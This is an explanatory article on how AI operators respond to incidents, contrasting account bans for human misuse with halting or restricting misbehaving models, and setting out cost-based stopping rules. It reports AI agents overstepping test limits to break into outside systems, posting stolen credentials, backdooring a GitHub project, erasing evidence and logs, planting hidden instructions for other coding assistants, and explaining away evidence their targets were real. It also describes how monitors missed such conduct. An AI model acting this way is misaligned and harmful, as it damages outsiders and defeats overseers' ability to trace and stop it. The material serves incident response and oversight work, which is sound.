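# Emergency response to AI incidents: revoking user access and halting a misbehaving model

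## Two kinds of emergency and the means of stopping each

Emergency response to AI incidents is what an operator does when its AI system is causing harm or seems about to. Much of the practice comes from computer security, where companies have long kept plans for break-ins and outages. With AI, the operator also has to determine whether the harm comes from a person using the system or from the system itself, because the remedy for one can be useless against the other.

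Two 2026 incidents at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, show the difference. On 8 October, OpenAI announced that it had banned clusters of ChatGPT accounts that it traced to Russia and Iran. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and the Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under seven invented bylines. ChatGPT wrote and edited text at the operators' request. Earlier, in July, AI models that OpenAI was putting through a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in search of answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Because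 there was no account to ban, OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the model.

The propaganda campaigns were misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. The break-in was a loss of control, which here means that a model acts in ways its developer or user did not intend and cannot readily correct or stop.

Some experts define "loss of control" more narrowly. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", and they discuss the misbehaviour of present models under reliability. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this strict definition because he is planning for catastrophes, but he acknowledges that the field has not agreed on a definition and that other response plans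 use broader ones. A broader definition suits emergency response better. OpenAI regained control in July, so the strict definition would probably exclude that incident, and an operator who had planned only for incidents that meet that definition would have had no plan for it.

### Why the source of the harm matters

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance, and a developer may run thousands of instances at once from the same weights. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions on its own.

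Banning an account cuts off the propagandist without changing the model's weights, so everyone else can go on using the model as safely as before. A fault in the weights affects every instance, no matter who is using it. Bengio and colleagues call a model misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. In one of their examples, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Taking the agent away from one player would not have helped the next, whose agent would have had the same fault.

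A fault present in every deployment of a model may do damage in only some of them. In the severe scenarios that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Capability and propensity are part of the model, but the setting varies between deployments. An agent with access to cloud computers can do things that a customer-service chatbot cannot, even if both run on the same model. The operator of a faulty model can therefore either withdraw the model or cut off its access to other systems. Cutting off access is usually less disruptive, but it doesn't fix the fault.

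### Who holds which switch

What an operator can withdraw depends on where the model's weights are stored. Users reach a hosted model only through servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and up to four parties may be involved. With a homework helper, for example, a developer trains the model and keeps the weights, a cloud company runs the model on its machines, and a tutoring business writes the helper. The helper sends each question from a pupil, the end user, to the model through a programming interface (an API) and shows the answer. Some services involve fewer parties, and someone who opens ChatGPT deals with the developer directly.

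The developer's switch is the most powerful, but by default it can't single out one customer, because the developer sees the business's traffic without seeing which customer is behind each request. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If a business repeatedly crosses a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it ends the whole organisation's access to the model, so one customer's misuse can cut off all the others.

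Businesses can avoid that by attaching an optional safety identifier to each request, a scrambled label that stays the same for each end user without revealing who they are. OpenAI can then hold back one person's answers while it runs further checks, or block that person's label outright. OpenAI currently has no way to lift a block, and a blocked person can get around it by opening a new account with the business, which only the business can prevent. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which apply to models that the company rates as high or critical risks for hacking, suspensions are temporary. If the business sends labels, OpenAI suspends only the one user, after human review and warnings. If it does not, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation. Some businesses reach models through a go-between, which has to pass the labels on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how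 Vercel does this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

A cloud host can also cut off a user's access to a model. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service, and customers must follow both AWS's rules and the developer's. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS can suspend a customer's access to a single model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or does not answer AWS's questions. For certain OpenAI and Anthropic models, AWS also retains some or all of the traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and it does not share this data with the developer. A developer may therefore know less than AWS about who is misusing its model on Bedrock.

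The business can close a customer's account, remove a tool from its product, or put a check between an agent and the outside world. OpenAI advises businesses whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare every proposed action with what they have approved, hold doubtful ones for a person to review, and block all actions when the check is down. Businesses approved to use a powerful model still have to set up these safeguards themselves. The end user has the least control, and can stop the task and revoke any passwords or keys the agent received for it.

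These parties do not yet have common rules for who should act first. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field needs, and response playbooks tailored to AI supply chains ranked third for cost-effectiveness.

### From one account to the whole model

The idea of a graded set of restrictions goes back to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Microsoft had already withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, which made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues expected such decisions to become harder as more customers came to depend on each model. Because a developer that can only shut a model down will hesitate to do so,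 they collected smaller remedies, many of them from other researchers' earlier work. They sorted the options into five groups: limits on users, on frequency, on capabilities, on types of use, and shutdown. The list comes with a four-stage response plan but does not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot enforce it on them.

Parts of the idea have since entered company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's plan to reduce access to a model when the company detects misuse, and to return to an earlier version or discontinue the model if the risk is serious enough.

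In the narrowest response, the developer blocks an account, a network address or a group of users. It can instead use an allowlist to admit only people it has approved, which helps when it knows an attack is under way but not which users are behind it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a standing arrangement of this kind for its security models. Approval for the Daybreak Blue tier covers only a specific person or service, project and model.

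Rate limits cap how many prompts users can send, how many calls the model can make to other programs, or how many people and applications can use it. They can also hold back a capability without anyone having planned it. In a hypothetical case in *Deployment corrections*, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run continuously, and someone directs them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose services are critical to safety, such as emergency services.

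Restrictions on a feature or tool reach every user at once. A developer can filter out answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus, reduce the amount of text the model can handle at a time, stop customers from retraining the model on their own data, or cut its connection to the web. O'Brien and colleagues also list training the model to remove the dangerous ability, but they concede that training on human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. A restriction on a type of use, such as running safety-critical machinery, depends on the developer knowing who its customers are and what they are building.

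The 2023 list has no entry for stopping one agent. The closest entry limits a model's autonomy, for instance its ability to set itself new sub-goals, but applies to the model's use in general. In practice, stopping an agent means ending the instance and revoking the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that let it into other systems. This is the natural first response to a misbehaving agent, but it may achieve little if other agents have already picked up its work, as some did in July.

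The developer can also roll the model back, replacing the current version with an earlier one, but this helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues write that if nobody can be sure of that, the developer may have to withdraw several versions at once. Shutting down the whole model can mean taking it off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the weights, or keeping it offline until independent reviewers approve its return. Any cloud company or partner that holds a copy of the weights has to stop its instances too.

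Misuse can also lead a company to shut a model down. In another of the paper's imagined cases, attackers learn to defeat a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping approved customers online, but withdraws the model from everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and keep misusing it.

| Restriction | Against misuse | Against loss of control |
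|---|---|---|
| One account | The first choice if the operator can identify the misuser | Weak: the same model keeps running in every other account |
| Rate limits | Slow down bulk abuse and buy time while the misuser is unknown | Slow a faulty model down and leave the fault in place |
| A feature or tool | Denies everyone the dangerous function, honest users included | Takes away the model's means of acting |
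| A type of use | Gives the developer grounds to penalise customers who break the rule | Keeps an unreliable model away from places where failure could kill |
| One agent | Ends one task, which the misuser can start again | The first choice if only one agent is misbehaving |
| One model version | Useful if many people can defeat that version's safeguards | Removes the fault if the earlier version does not share it |
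| The whole model | A last resort, when blocking users and repairing filters both fail | Necessary when no available version is safe to run |

Gruetzemacher extends the scale to catastrophes in which the operator can no longer stop the model. His measures range from isolating parts of the network to shutting down power supplies, and he accepts that the most extreme would themselves do catastrophic damage. These measures are more a matter for national emergency planning than for an AI company to decide.

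In a serious case, operators will probably combine measures from the table. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a hypothetical attack in which a hostile group uses a model for phishing or to tamper with industrial control systems. The developer blocks the attackers if it can identify them, and otherwise admits only vetted users. It can also add rate limits and restrict the model's ability to act on its own, and it coordinates with government and industry throughout. The response is easier in this scenario because the developer knows from the outset that people are behind the attack. In a real incident, the first sign may be only a burst of strange traffic.

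## Deciding whether to ban a user or stop the model

### The first hours

An operator usually has to act before it knows whether a person or a model is causing the harm. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The cause could have been an intruder, a careless employee or a misbehaving agent. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run of the test and isolated the machines. Finding out why the agent had done it took far longer, and AISI (2026) published its study of the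 causes on 23 October.

Preserving evidence comes first, because the later steps can destroy it. Restarting a machine wipes its memory, and rebuilding a server can overwrite its files. When OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server, it took the server offline but preserved the storage. Two weeks later, it saved the files that agents had stashed in a stranger's account on an outside service, including passwords and keys for Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, so the companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

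The evidence has to be kept where the agent can't reach it. The agent in AISI's test ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which the company restricts to approved security work. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) recounts that when a bystander publicly warned that the agent's code was malicious, the agent rewrote the project branch's history to remove the evidence. OpenAI also found models trying to erase or alter their own message logs, but no attempt it saw affected the logs its monitors read.

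Staff should record the model's exact version, instructions, tools and active safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An operator who recorded only the model's name might withdraw a fairly safe product, or test the safe setup and wrongly clear the dangerous one.

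The next step is to separate what staff observed from what they think it means. For example, they may observe that an agent uploaded malicious software and infer that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic had to withdraw an interpretation of this kind. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It described them as closer to operational failures because Claude repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In September, after a fuller analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real, and that it should not have relied on Claude's own account of its beliefs. The interpretation affects the remedy, because disconnecting the test from the internet would fix an honest mistake, but a model that explains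 away warnings could do so again elsewhere.

Staff then limit the damage before looking for the cause. If the harm is continuing, they shouldn't wait for a complete copy of the evidence. Cutting a machine's network connection stops most attacks on outsiders and leaves the files in place.

### Questions that point to the cause

The first question is whether anyone asked for the behaviour. AISI had told its agent to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Nobody had told it to invent people or deceive strangers, which suggests that the problem lay with the model. But instructions rarely cover everything. AISI had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some prompts led it to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI doubts that these errors fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed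 to solve the task properly.

An automatic alert isn't enough to decide whether to ban the user or stop the model either. OpenAI monitors some agents for signs that they have misunderstood their users, and its *Misalignment monitoring* warns businesses that a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed. Somebody has to compare the user's request with the agent's actions. If the user is suspected of misuse, the reviewer has to check the account's whole history, since a person can split an attack into requests that each look harmless.

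The model is the more likely cause if the behaviour recurs across many unrelated accounts, and the user is if only one account produces it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find such faults from how users respond when something has gone wrong. AISI had test runs to compare instead of accounts. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. These figures suggest that the models differ but don't prove it, because AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions, as The Hacker News points out.

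The runs were also not entirely separate, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. A cluster of customer accounts can also have a hidden link, such as a single group of misusers or a single web page with planted instructions, so staff should look for one before they blame the model. Finding no other cases is also weak evidence. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident, and its later search covered roughly 481 million.

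A more direct test is to replay the task. Staff run the agent many times from a point shortly before the harmful act, inside a sealed copy of its surroundings, and can then do the same with other models. When Anthropic did this with the GitHub attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0–13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Since the task and the starting point were the same, most of the difference must come from the model. If all four had attacked equally often, the task would have been the more likely cause.

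Staff can also change one detail at a time. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in one of Anthropic's incidents, attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer instructions might therefore be a reasonable first remedy for Opus 4.7, but they would not be enough for Mythos 5, and the operator would have to take away the model's access.

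A single run can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most replays. Replays can also mislead, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in one, and they take time to build. They are more useful for deciding whether a model can return to use than whether to pause it.

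Finally, staff need to know whether someone has hijacked the account or the agent. If so, the account holder may have done nothing wrong, and neither a ban nor a shutdown is obviously the right response.

### Stolen accounts, planted text and unlawful shortcuts

When an account is stolen, the first step is to lock it, cancel its passwords and keys, and contact the owner another way. A permanent ban would punish the victim, and the thief could still move to another account. If the thief is a person, the model can usually stay online for everyone else.

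In July, an OpenAI agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could get them. Anything the agents did with those credentials would have appeared under the names of real customers. Hugging Face could cancel the credentials, but only OpenAI could stop the agents from looking for more. Cancelling credentials alone had also done little at OpenAI. It revoked its agents' credentials for the internal server on 5 July and resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

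An agent can also pick up instructions planted in a web page, an email or a document, which is known as prompt injection. The agent in AISI's test tried this on other people's agents. In a GitHub discussion, it hid a message that software could read but a person viewing the page could not see, and addressed it to coding assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If one of those assistants had obeyed, banning its user would have achieved nothing, because the user would have asked for something ordinary. The operator should pause that agent first and then revoke its credentials, because the planted text may have included an instruction to send them to someone.

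The text is still on the page, however, and the next agent may read it. The operator has to block the page or get its host to remove the text, as AISI did with GitHub. If the same trick works on many users' agents, the model is too easily steered, and the operator may need to switch off the model's web access for everyone until it has a fix. The operator should also ban whoever planted the text, if that person has an account. In AISI's case there was no such person, because a model had written the text.

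A user can also set a lawful task that the agent pursues by unlawful means. In an exercise, Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name and attacked it, although its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real. In such cases, the agent has to be stopped first, and the user keeps the account. For this situation, OpenAI has built a check into its Astra models that can pause or end a single conversation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to compare the agent's actions with what they wanted and to leave the task stopped if they cannot tell whether it should continue. Because the check runs alongside the agent, the agent may already have finished a harmful action, and stopping the conversation does not undo it.

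Stopping the agent may not be enough in this case either. If replays show that the model takes the same shortcut for other users, the operator has to restrict or withdraw it. If the user saw what the agent was doing and kept giving it similar tasks, the user is exploiting the fault, and a ban is also justified.

### When an alert justifies a stop

Most alerts are uncertain when they arrive, so the operator needs a way to decide without proof. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm that stopping would avert if it is, and C the loss that stopping would cause. If the operator carries on, it loses p × H on average. If it stops, it loses C whether or not the alert was real. It should therefore stop when p × H exceeds C, or when p exceeds C ÷ H.

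Suppose that pausing a test run costs $20,000 in idle machines and delayed work, and that a real break-in would do $2 million of damage. The threshold for pausing is then a probability of $20,000 ÷ $2 million, or 1%, that the alert is real. At a probability of 5%, carrying on has an expected cost of $100,000, five times the cost of the pause. Staff who wait until they think the alert is more likely real than false are using a threshold of 50%, which is fifty times too high.

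The result is very different for a whole company. OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. That is about $5.7 million an hour. The figure is rough, since annualised revenue usually extrapolates from a single month, and a short outage would not make every subscriber ask for a refund. Taken at face value, it means an hour's complete shutdown costs more than the $2 million of harm, so the shutdown would not be justified even if the harm were certain. For a 1% chance of harm to justify it, the harm would have to reach about $570 million.

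Narrower switches change the answer, because C shrinks with the amount of service the operator turns off:

| What the operator stops | Cost | Probability above which stopping pays, if it averts $2 million of harm |
|---|---|---|
| One customer who spends $1 million a year, for an hour | $114 | 0.006% |
| One test run | $20,000 | 1% |
| A feature that brings in 1% of revenue, for an hour | $57,000 | 2.9% |
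| Every product, for an hour | $5.7 million | None |

A narrow switch may also avert less of the harm. Suppose half of the $2 million in harm would come through one customer's account and the rest through other users of the same feature. If the alert has a 2% chance of being real, suspending the customer averts an expected $20,000 of harm for $114. Turning off the feature averts $40,000 but costs $57,000, so it isn't worth it. Once the probability passes about 5.7%, the wider switch is better. An operator with both switches can suspend the customer immediately and turn off the feature if the evidence gets stronger, while an operator with only the wider switch has to either wait or shut everyone out.

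The formula works best for modest harms that happen often enough to average out. A company can absorb a hundred unnecessary pauses and end each one in minutes, but nobody can recall stolen weights or a published recipe for a virus. When the harm would be irreversible, an operator should stop the model even if the risk is well below the calculated threshold. The arithmetic is also unreliable for tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $100,000, enough to justify the $20,000 pause, but no one can tell one in a million from one in a hundred million during an emergency.

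H must include harm to outsiders. AISI's agent targeted people who had nothing to do with the test, and in one of Anthropic's incidents, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that Mythos 5 had uploaded. A company that counts only its own losses will set H too low and stop too late. A company will also set C too low if it counts its lost revenue but ignores the effect on customers who depend on the service.

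The hardest number to estimate is p. Suppose that one run in 10,000 involves a real violation, and that a monitor catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so an alert alone has slightly less than a 1% chance of being real. Even with this good monitor, that probability is just below the threshold for the $20,000 pause. A second, independent sign of trouble would raise it well above the threshold.

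Real monitors rarely come with such figures. LLMBase describes a period in which OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. This record gives little idea how often a top-level alert would be real. A fault in the model can also make p look too low. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which checks models' written reasoning after the fact, would have missed Mythos 5's upload because the reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated.

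However, not knowing p is a poor reason to wait. If staff think p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 5%, and they should pause the $20,000 run.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has adopted a simpler rule for severe alerts that doesn't require estimating p, H or C. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes automatic detectors that pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system calls in the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

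Under the formula, someone has to show that the alert is likely enough to be real, whereas OpenAI's rule puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. Suppose that after half an hour staff have reduced the probability to 0.5% but can't rule the alert out. With $2 million at stake, staff following the formula would let the $20,000 run continue. Under OpenAI's rule they would pause it, which is the better choice if the harm could exceed $4 million. That seems a reasonable assumption for the most severe alerts, especially once the estimate includes damage to other companies. The rule also leaves less room for the judgement that staff made on 27 June, when they traced an alert to a security test and let the test continue.

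Such a strict rule is practical because it applies to narrow targets. OpenAI requires the monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by reward). In August it extended the monitoring to all tool use by Astra. Pausing a training run or an evaluation delays research but doesn't interrupt the company's revenue. The monitoring itself is a larger and more regular expense, using roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

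Half an hour may still be too long. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for an alert to go out after the system detects something, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone pauses it. On 11 July, agents uploaded a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face at 04:35. Three minutes later they had secrets from its servers, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials for other agents to use. When a pause costs as little as $20,000, it makes more sense to pause the agent first and investigate while it is stopped. OpenAI is moving partway towards this with a system that will automatically end an evaluation if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly.

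## Banning accounts and taking down misuse operations

Once staff conclude that a person is behind the harm, they usually ban that person's account. The ban doesn't remove what the person has already made with the model. Removing fake profiles, websites or shared files is called a takedown. An AI company can ban users itself, but it depends on social networks, web hosts and publishers for most takedowns.

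### How a ban proceeds

The first hint of misuse can come from inside or outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. An AI company can catch a propaganda campaign earlier than a social network can, because the operators use its model to plan and write before they post. But the company can't see where the material goes afterwards, so it also needs tips from people who monitor the places where it appears. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce daily pro-Russian material for a radio station. Anthropic first identified the operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

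A reviewer then goes through the account's history to work out its purpose. Most of the radio material read like the work of a local journalist. But the same user also had Claude write staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president, and forge letters from its defence ministry. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar focus on patterns of behaviour over isolated exchanges.

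Investigators next look for related accounts, for example by comparing payment details, network addresses and uploaded files. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 seemingly unrelated fake news sites. Anthropic traced them all to one Claude account because the agency had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted them together. The search is harder when one person has many accounts. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware author who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation to make one small improvement, and then abandoned it. Each account on its own might have belonged to anyone fixing a piece of Windows code, and banning it had no effect on the malware author, who had already stopped using it.

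Ideally, the company closes every account in the cluster at once. If it closes them one by one, the operators can learn what gave them away while they still have other accounts to use. The company can usually take another day to investigate a propaganda campaign that has already run for a year, but some attacks move too fast for a full investigation. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In a case like that, it makes more sense to close the known accounts immediately and look for the rest afterwards.

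The ban has to cover website logins and API keys, the secret strings that let programs reach the model, and it has to end open sessions. Anthropic found a group in China's Hunan province with thirteen agents that gathered documents on a schedule, and some of the group's other work continued while its members were away. If a ban only blocks new logins, agents like these could keep running.

The AI company cannot repair some of the damage itself. A French-speaking activist who used Claude to break into European political websites hid a backdoor on one victim's server and tampered with the backups, so that restoring them would have let him back in. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, created new keys inside victims' accounts to keep their access after a password change. Only the victims can clean this up, so the AI company has to tell them. Other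 companies need warning too, so Anthropic publishes attackers' network addresses and domain names for others to block, and shares intelligence with industry partners and governments.

Referral to the police requires a separate decision. That decision is fairly mechanical for images of child abuse. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. Software produced 12,614 of them by matching uploads against known images. For threats of violence, staff must judge whether someone is planning an attack, writing a thriller or venting. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals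 in Q3 2026*.

The last step is the appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned Claude users to log in with the banned account and fill out a form that goes to the safeguards team. Individual users banned for breaking the usage policy can still download their data or delete the account without contacting the company.

### One user or the whole organisation

When the account belongs to an organisation, the company has to decide how far the ban should extend. In the radio case, Anthropic banned the organisation as well as the account, since the propaganda was the organisation's business. The decision is often less clear. In two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, an advertising or marketing firm ran the campaign alongside ordinary commercial work. Banning the whole firm also cuts off employees who have never heard of the campaign, but banning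 one employee won't stop the campaign if the managers can give the job to a colleague. The whole firm should lose access if its managers directed the misuse. If one employee acted alone, the company can ban that employee and alert the employer.

An organisation-wide ban may also leave access, administration, appeals and billing out of sync, according to the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. The post is weak evidence that this happens often, but an administrator who is locked out along with everyone else would struggle to find out which employee caused the ban.

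Stolen API keys make the choice harder, because the misuse appears to come from an innocent customer. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and built a tool that rotated between them so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. As with a stolen account, the remedy is to cancel the key rather than ban its owner, though the customer's product may stop working until someone installs a new key.

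Criminals also collect stolen keys and resell access to Claude through them, replacing each key when its allowance runs out. The developer sees the name of the key's owner but cannot directly see the buyer, so a banned user can return as a reseller's customer. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

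A cloud platform creates a similar gap even when no crime is involved, since someone banned by Anthropic may still be using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. To close the gap, the two companies would have to share the identities of banned customers, but then a customer banned by mistake at one company could lose access through both.

### What the companies' own figures show

Almost all statistics on bans come from the companies that impose them. Anthropic publishes the most regular series, with totals in its reports from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and, most recently, July 2026.

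| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the later six-month period, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take more than 650 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, so software almost certainly makes most of these decisions. The higher success rate of appeals suggests that the software also made more mistakes, although Anthropic may have become more willing to grant appeals.

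The number of mistaken bans could be far higher than 42,000, because users appealed only about 3.5% of bans. Assuming that bans nobody appealed were mistaken as often as appealed ones gives about 1.2 million, which is probably much too high. Wrongly banned users have a strong reason to appeal, while fraudsters with hundreds of throwaway accounts can simply move on to another one.

The totals are also a poor measure of how much harm Anthropic prevented, since the company bans people for opening an account in an unsupported country as well as for dangerous requests. Serious misuse makes up a small part of the bans. Anthropic studied hackers' methods using 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026.

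OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. To be useful, the report would have to include how many accounts staff considered referring to the police and what the police found when they followed up.

### The campaigns of October 2026

The number of accounts OpenAI banned over the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns it exposed on 8 October is unknown. OpenAI's report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that both groups reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI already barred users in Russia, so the Russian group had evaded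 one block before the company banned it.

The Russian operators relied on ChatGPT less than headlines suggested. Their front organisation, the Social Research Center, mostly published original work by its unwitting local staff. According to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used it mainly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. In one scheme, they posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for him.

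Losing ChatGPT would not have stopped any of this. The operators could still have written to schools and paid their researchers, but they would have had to write their own reports. The reports ChatGPT wrote for them also exposed them. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' attempt to save work with AI had helped get them caught. Banning the operators therefore cut off a good source of intelligence about them as well as their access to the tool.

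Publicity may have hurt the operation more than the bans did. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign five on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given to a campaign it disrupted. The scale grades influence operations from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. The evidence for the campaign's reach is mixed. The Polish politician's response was public, but some of the other evidence comes from the operators' own reports, and CNA notes that they asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could take credit for.

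The Iranians relied on ChatGPT more heavily, using it to polish articles and write pitches to editors. Their known articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign had been publishing for about 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little attention.

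OpenAI could not take down the articles itself. Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT*, citing NBC News, reports that the British publication Middle East Monitor had run at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later removed their pages. The X and Instagram accounts of another invented journalist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared to be suspended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* notes that OpenAI also passed information about both campaigns to the authorities.

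### Whether banned users come back

Many banned operators return. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes new bans on a Russian operation that the company had written about a year or so earlier. The operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. OpenAI's June 2025 report lists another group, STORM-2035, under "recidivist influence activity". Blocking a whole country is no more reliable than banning accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes bans on people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology firm and had reached ChatGPT through VPNs. They had uploaded a document explaining how to set up social media accounts that platforms would not detect.

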